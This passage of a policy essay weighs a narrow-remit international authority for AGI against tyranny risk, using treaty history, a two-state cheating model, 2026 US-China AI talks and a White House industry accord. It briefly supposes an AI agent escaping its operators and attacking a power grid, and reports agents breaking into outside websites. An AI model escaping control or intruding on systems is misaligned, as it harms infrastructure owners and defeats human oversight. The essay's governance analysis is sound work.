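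An expiry date does little if the authority has grown stronger by then. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat, but by then other countries were catching up. MacAskill and Hadshar want the first AGI project to be temporary too, because people will be better at designing a permanent government once AGI can help them. If their fears about the project's power are justified, the project could ignore the deadline. A deadline would be more effective if the members' keys or signed messages also expired on that date, so that the computers stopped unless governments agreed to renew them.

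The right to leave helps a member only if the member can manage on its own afterwards. A country that left an AGI project might go without the model, and one that left MIRI's treaty would first have to give up its large clusters. Making it easier to leave protects members better but produces more hold-outs, such as North Korea.

Being able to leave also matters because people compare governments. *Singleton*, a LessWrong essay, asks whether nineteenth-century Britain would have become more democratic without the example of revolutionary France, and whether the communist governments of eastern Europe would have fallen if so many people had been unable to flee. The essay's informal reading of history is otherwise fairly hopeful, because dictatorships have not been very stable and severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. But nearly all of those governments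 had neighbours. The closest cases to a single world government are isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan, none of which was a modern democracy.

### The alternatives to an authority

Supporters of an international authority can reply that the world may be more tyrannical without one. Some dangerous technologies already give a few people enormous power. According to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), the Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry calls nuclear weapons "monarchic" because they let very few people kill a very large number, with no time for Congress to authorise a war. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* finds that governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic, for instance by reducing secrecy and the concentration of power in the executive, but that nuclear war is too fast and destructive to control adequately.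 An authority that removed these weapons might therefore leave power less concentrated than it is now.

AI could concentrate power further. MacAskill and Hadshar think autocracy would be likely if one company built the first AGI and trained it to obey the chief executive, and still a major risk otherwise. The company's board and shareholders could object, but the chief executive might outwit or ignore them. MacAskill and Hadshar think the government would more probably take over the project in a hurry, without other countries. A race between national projects could also end with one government far ahead of the rest.

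A national monopoly might not need a new law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the American president direct industry for national defence, might allow the government to take so much computing power that nobody else could train the largest models. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The monopoly's remit would be as narrow as MAGIC's, but no foreign government would have a vote or a key.

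Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but proposes ways to make one safer. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over new training runs. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and a separate division would plan for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. These checks would be useful against a reckless manager but weaker against a president determined to use the project for himself, because they would all be inside the government he led. Using a decisive lead without violence, while letting adversaries keep their sovereignty, would be "a very fine needle to thread", she writes, and might prove impossible.

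The reply is strongest against people who reject an authority simply because it could become tyrannical. *Singleton* treats a stable world tyranny as a catastrophe comparable to extinction, and compares the two risks directly. Suppose an authority would lower the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points. If its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny were 8 per cent, but 3 per cent if the public could see its records, it would be worth creating only with open records. If those chances were 20 and 10 per cent, it would not be worth creating either way. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these, and one commenter on the essay also doubted the benefit, since a world government could still face civil wars, secession and terrorism.

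The comparison with a race also works only if the race would produce a single winner. If AI progress is gradual and many countries share it, no government gets a lasting monopoly, and people could reasonably prefer the present disorder to a central authority. If progress is sudden enough to give one country control of the world, it could give an international project the same control. The multinational project is then better mainly because several governments hold the keys, a protection that a national project with an equally narrow remit would lack. A German would be safer under Intelsat for AGI than under an American monopoly, because Germany would hold one of the nine keys. An Indian would receive a small share of the profits and a promise that the project would respect India's sovereignty, but would have hardly any more say than under the monopoly.

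## Does a narrow remit make agreement and enforcement feasible?

Keys, vetoes and kill switches matter only if governments set up an authority. The objection that such an authority is infeasible combines three problems: governments have to agree to it, keep to the agreement, and do both before the technology is beyond their control.

### Whether governments would agree

A government that joins a limited-purpose authority keeps control of its taxes, courts and schools, so it has less to lose and less to defend to its own parliament. It also needs to share only one fear with the other members. A treaty on one danger requires much less than the unity that Niebuhr doubted mutual fear could create.

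The 1963 nuclear test ban is good evidence that a narrow remit makes agreement easier. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had discussed a ban on all nuclear tests for years, but could not agree on how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of tremors that might have been underground explosions. They finally left out underground tests, and in less than two weeks their negotiators finished a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

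The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and members stopped trading in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined.

But both treaties left military power almost untouched. The superpowers went on testing underground, and France and China, which were still developing their weapons, refused to sign the test ban. The ozone-depleting chemicals were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and companies soon found substitutes. A state would find it easier to give up control of fishing, aviation and postal rates together than of the one technology that may decide its next war. If it makes the wrong choice about that technology, it may soon lose control of domestic matters too, such as its schools.

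A narrower remit helps when negotiators can leave out the issue that blocks agreement, as they left underground tests out of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. It does not help when the obstacle is the dangerous technology itself. In 1946, the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed over who would take the first risk in controlling atomic energy, and giving the proposed authority fewer powers would not have settled that.

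### Whether they would obey

A single clear rule is easier to check than a general promise to behave well. The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed a simple rule under which any national uranium mine would be a violation. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was also easier to check, because a nuclear test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive dust that other countries can collect from aircraft.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans only one class of weapon, but it created no inspectors and compliance is hard to check. Countries found it easy to sign partly because violations were so hard to detect. The Soviet Union helped write it, then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992.

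AI falls between these cases. Satellites can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but small clusters and new training methods are much harder to detect. Small clusters also matter more each year as methods improve.

Someone then has to punish violators. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, and Iran's 2026 referral to the Security Council faced two likely vetoes. The ozone treaty could rely on a trade ban because no government would go to war over refrigerants. If a nuclear power breaks limits on advanced AI because it has decided it needs the technology to survive, members may have to either accept the violation or risk a war, and each would prefer that another member took the risk.

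A narrow remit can even make punishment harder, because an authority with one subject has fewer favours to withhold than the European Communities did.

### A race between two states

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Suppose two fictional states, Ardenia and Belmar, are equally advanced in AI and both start at zero points. Whichever builds superintelligence first gains 100 points of wealth and power, and the other loses 100. Racing also brings a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each state loses 200 points, an average loss of 20 points each.

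If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The possible gain and loss cancel out, leaving each with an expected −20 points. If both sign a treaty and obey it, each stays at zero, which is 20 points better than if both race.

A narrow remit matters because this margin is small. A full world government might lower each state's score by 25 points through lost freedom, and then both would rather race. A limited-purpose authority that lowered it by only 5 points would still be worth joining.

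Suppose Ardenia signs and cheats. If Belmar doesn't notice, Ardenia is certain to win and gets 100 minus the 20 for the danger, or 80. If Belmar notices in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race at −20. When the chance of detection is 50 per cent, cheating is worth half of 80 minus half of 20, which is 30. Obeying is worth zero, so Ardenia cheats. Cheating remains the better choice unless the chance of detection is at least 80 per cent.

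Belmar can do the same calculation, so it must estimate how likely Ardenia is to cheat. If Belmar is honest and Ardenia cheats, Belmar gets −20 if it detects the cheating and −120 if it doesn't, which averages −70 with a 50 per cent chance of detection. Racing from the start gives −20, so Belmar should join only if it thinks the chance that Ardenia will cheat is below 20/70, or about 29 per cent.

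The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger prize.

| Points the winner gains and the loser loses | Chance of detection that makes cheating pointless | Belmar should join if the chance that Ardenia cheats is below (50 per cent detection) | The same limit with 90 per cent detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 100 | 80 per cent | 29 per cent | 67 per cent |
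| 1,000 | 98 per cent | 4 per cent | 17 per cent |

Better inspection helps in every row, but a large enough prize outweighs the benefit. If winning means permanent control of the world, Belmar needs inspectors who almost never fail or a rival it trusts almost completely.

Punishment can make up for weak inspection. With a prize of 100 and 50 per cent detection, Ardenia will obey if cheating brings a penalty of more than 60 points on top of the renewed race. With a prize of 1,000, the penalty has to exceed 960, which is about as bad as losing the race. Trade sanctions are unlikely to do that much harm.

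How much inspection a treaty needs also depends on how dangerous governments think the technology is. If both put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent, the average loss from racing is 100 points, and with a prize of 100 neither gains by cheating even if there are no inspectors. If they put it at 1 per cent, inspectors have to catch 98 per cent of cheats. People who try to persuade governments that superintelligence is dangerous may therefore do as much for a treaty as people who design inspections, but only if both governments are persuaded and each knows that the other is.

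Real governments bargain repeatedly and have internal disagreements, and there are more than two of them. A third state with its own AI programme would also have to be caught and deterred.

### The talks between the United States and China

Governments have so far agreed mainly to talk. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed on the details in September, when Xi visited Washington.

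*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), a short text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", a further exchange in November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The American version, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is nearly the same but calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Neither text obliges anyone to limit, license or inspect anything. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

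The incident channel could still be useful. Hackers, or an AI agent that has escaped its operators' control, might attack a Chinese power grid from American computers, and Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. The channel would reduce the danger of a mistaken war, and neither side would have to give up any capability to join it.

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned against "illusions" about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres in other countries.

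Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific governments. Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

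The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In an NBC interview, reported in the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump said that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions.

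Bessent was more specific about weapons, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi and President Biden similarly affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a rule is very narrow, but outsiders cannot check whether a person made a decision or only approved a machine's choice. It also leaves both governments free to build the strongest AI they can.

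Trump's view of the competition is more discouraging for a treaty. "Whoever wins SI wins", he said on 20 November, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He also said that the United States was ahead and China second. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, thought in the same article that Washington wanted the two countries to manage the risks together while it kept its technological lead. Bessent said that the agreement on weapons would not affect the competition and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead. Chinese officials have little reason to sign a permanent limit on those terms.

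Trump may also be less able to deliver an agreement. His party lost both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November, and an analyst in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said this had made it harder for him to keep his promises. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make weaker agreements alone, but the next president can drop them just as easily, so China would have to give less weight to whatever it was offered.

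On the other hand, within about six months of agreeing to talk, the two governments agreed that some joint limits were desirable. Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails as late as September. Meanwhile, AI agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government portal, which gave officials real incidents to worry about as well as forecasts.

### What the companies have promised

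On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and make sure they do not break into other people's systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will each check that this monitoring works, and a committee of the company's board will receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, including the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

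Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and, to a large extent, how. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies did not agree to limit the size of their models or the speed of their work, and no foreign company signed.

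An executive order from the same day gave officials sixty days to propose a federal definition of super intelligence. Any authority limited to superintelligence would need a definition too. If the American one covers all AI, as Trump's use of the word suggests, it could not be used to set a narrow remit.

Some people in the industry have asked governments for much more. In a May 2023 blog post, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an agreement to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year. They expected the largest projects to eventually need an international inspectorate like the IAEA. In October 2025, a few employees of AI companies and tens of thousands of other people signed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it.

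None of these calls bound the people who signed them or their employers. OpenAI did not promise to slow down if its competitors refused, for much the same reason that Ardenia would not disarm alone. A company may want everyone to slow down but still prefer racing to slowing down alone. The calls are evidence that the companies would not necessarily fight an international limit, which would remove an obstacle at home, but Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on the limit.

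### A project of the middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, proposes that countries that cannot wait for Washington and Beijing could build advanced AI together. It addresses "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies with substantial AI skills and resources. The first author, Adrien Abecassis, is not the Abecassis who worked on MIRI's draft treaty.

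By one estimate, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Countries other than the United States and China therefore have two bad options. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier could steal their data, cut off their service, keep the best abilities for itself or impose unfavourable terms of trade. If they limit their use of those models, they may fall behind in science, industry and war.

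The bridge powers would pool their computers, their specialised data and the expensive early stage of training, and bet on methods that need less computing than their rivals use. According to the blueprint, industries that need very reliable AI would also prefer a supplier with strong courts and data protection. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that includes people who left for California long ago, whom the project would have to persuade to come home.

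Computing power is the harder problem. If the estimates are right, countries outside the United States and China together have about a tenth of the world's total, less than a seventh of the American share. Abecassis and colleagues think these countries could produce frontier models within a few years by coordinating their use of existing and planned computers, but that keeping up would probably take much more investment. They cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for cooperation. Airbus is the closer comparison, since it had a strong American competitor. Founded in 1970, it took more than thirty years to match Boeing's annual airliner deliveries.

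This proposal does not need the great powers' consent because it gives nobody authority over anyone else. The members would gain a model of their own, but they could not stop an American or Chinese project. In the two-state example they would be a third competitor, and a treaty would then need three signatures. If they kept pace, they would have much more bargaining power than the Europeans had in the Intelsat talks of 1964. They might use it to get a better treaty, or decide that they no longer needed one. A bridge-power project is therefore better seen as protection against the failure of an international authority than as a step towards one.

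### Whether there is time

Limited authorities have usually taken years to create. The IAEA opened almost four years after Eisenhower proposed it, and even the relatively quick Intelsat agreements took two. A compute limit can become ineffective in about two years at moderate rates of progress, so a treaty that takes four years to complete may be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

A narrow subject makes a treaty quicker to draft, as the 1963 test ban suggests, but drafting does not take up most of the time governments need to reach agreement. The test ban's negotiators finished quickly because their governments had already decided, after years of talks and the Cuban missile crisis, that they wanted a treaty.

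In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a research note for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that governments define certain levels of AI ability in advance. When a model reaches them, the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for one month and call other countries together to draft treaties.

The plan would commit governments to very little before the trigger, and officials who doubt that AI will become so powerful could easily agree to it, since they expect never to have to act. The American pause would also be short. A country with a lead of several months can lose one and stay ahead, so the United States would give up much less by going first than it would have in 1946.

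Four weeks is an extremely tight timetable, however. In 1945 delegates from fifty countries needed two months in San Francisco to finish the UN Charter, even though the great powers had drafted most of it the previous autumn. MacAskill's convention would also have to deal with the many problems that an intelligence explosion might cause. Four weeks might be enough to adopt one narrow rule that experts had already written, but hardly enough to settle who owns the profits, who may build AI weapons and who controls the first AGI.

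The trigger is another weak point. Somebody has to test the models and announce that one has crossed the line. The company that built it would then lose a month, so it might avoid the decisive test or argue that the result was unclear. After the announcement, the United States would have to hold back its own companies, while China could continue unless it had promised to hold back too. A government that expected to win would also have less reason to compromise after the trigger, because it would know that it was ahead.

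Forethought thinks the plan could be feasible if governments can agree quickly enough, but is unsure whether enforcement and the technical details would work. The convention might be more useful as a deadline for work done beforehand. If governments already had a tested inspection system and a draft treaty on one subject, a month could be enough to sign the treaty, though not to ratify it.

### How concessions weaken the checks

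The great powers have always asked for something in return for joining. At San Francisco, many smaller countries objected to the veto planned for the five permanent members of the Security Council. The American senator Tom Connally, by his own account, tore up a copy of the draft charter in front of them to show what would happen if they voted against the veto. They gave way, and the great powers joined the UN, but it could not act against any of them.

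The AI proposals make similar bargains. MIRI's draft lets the United States and China each block action against themselves. Intelsat for AGI gives the Americans a permanent majority, and Forethought openly says that limiting other countries' influence makes the plan more feasible. These terms help answer the charge that such a body is infeasible, but they make the charge of tyranny harder to answer, because the countries most able to abuse the technology get the most protection from the body meant to prevent abuse.

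The two-state example helps to show which concessions do the most damage. Suppose Ardenia is now ahead and has an 80 per cent chance of winning the 100-point prize. Racing is worth 40 points to Ardenia and −80 to Belmar. Ardenia will not join a treaty that leaves it at zero, but Belmar would give up nearly 80 points to avoid the race. If Belmar pays Ardenia between 40 and 80 points, for example in profits, both are better off than in a race.

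Ardenia might still cheat, and then the payments would stop. With 90 per cent detection, cheating is worth 44 points on average, because Ardenia usually ends up back in a race it expects to win. A payment of 50 is therefore enough to deter cheating. If Ardenia demands a veto over inspections of its own territory, detection falls to zero and cheating is worth 80. Belmar would then have to pay more than 80, and it would rather race than pay that much.

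Belmar can therefore concede money, prestige and the location of the headquarters, but not an exemption from inspection. With an exemption, Belmar would disarm and be certain to lose, scoring −120, which is worse than the −80 it would score with no treaty.

Giving one member a majority vote is a fairly harmless concession if the vote covers budgets and contracts, as most votes in Intelsat did. But if it covers who may use the AGI, that member controls a technology the others helped to pay for. To prevent this, MacAskill proposes divided keys and foreign data centres, which would give the allies a physical check that the American majority could not outvote.

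A great power may refuse those checks. On 20 November Trump also said that his government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, KJZZ reported. MacAskill wants half of his project's computing power to be outside the United States. The allies could try to build that half with their own companies, but they would still need American chips.
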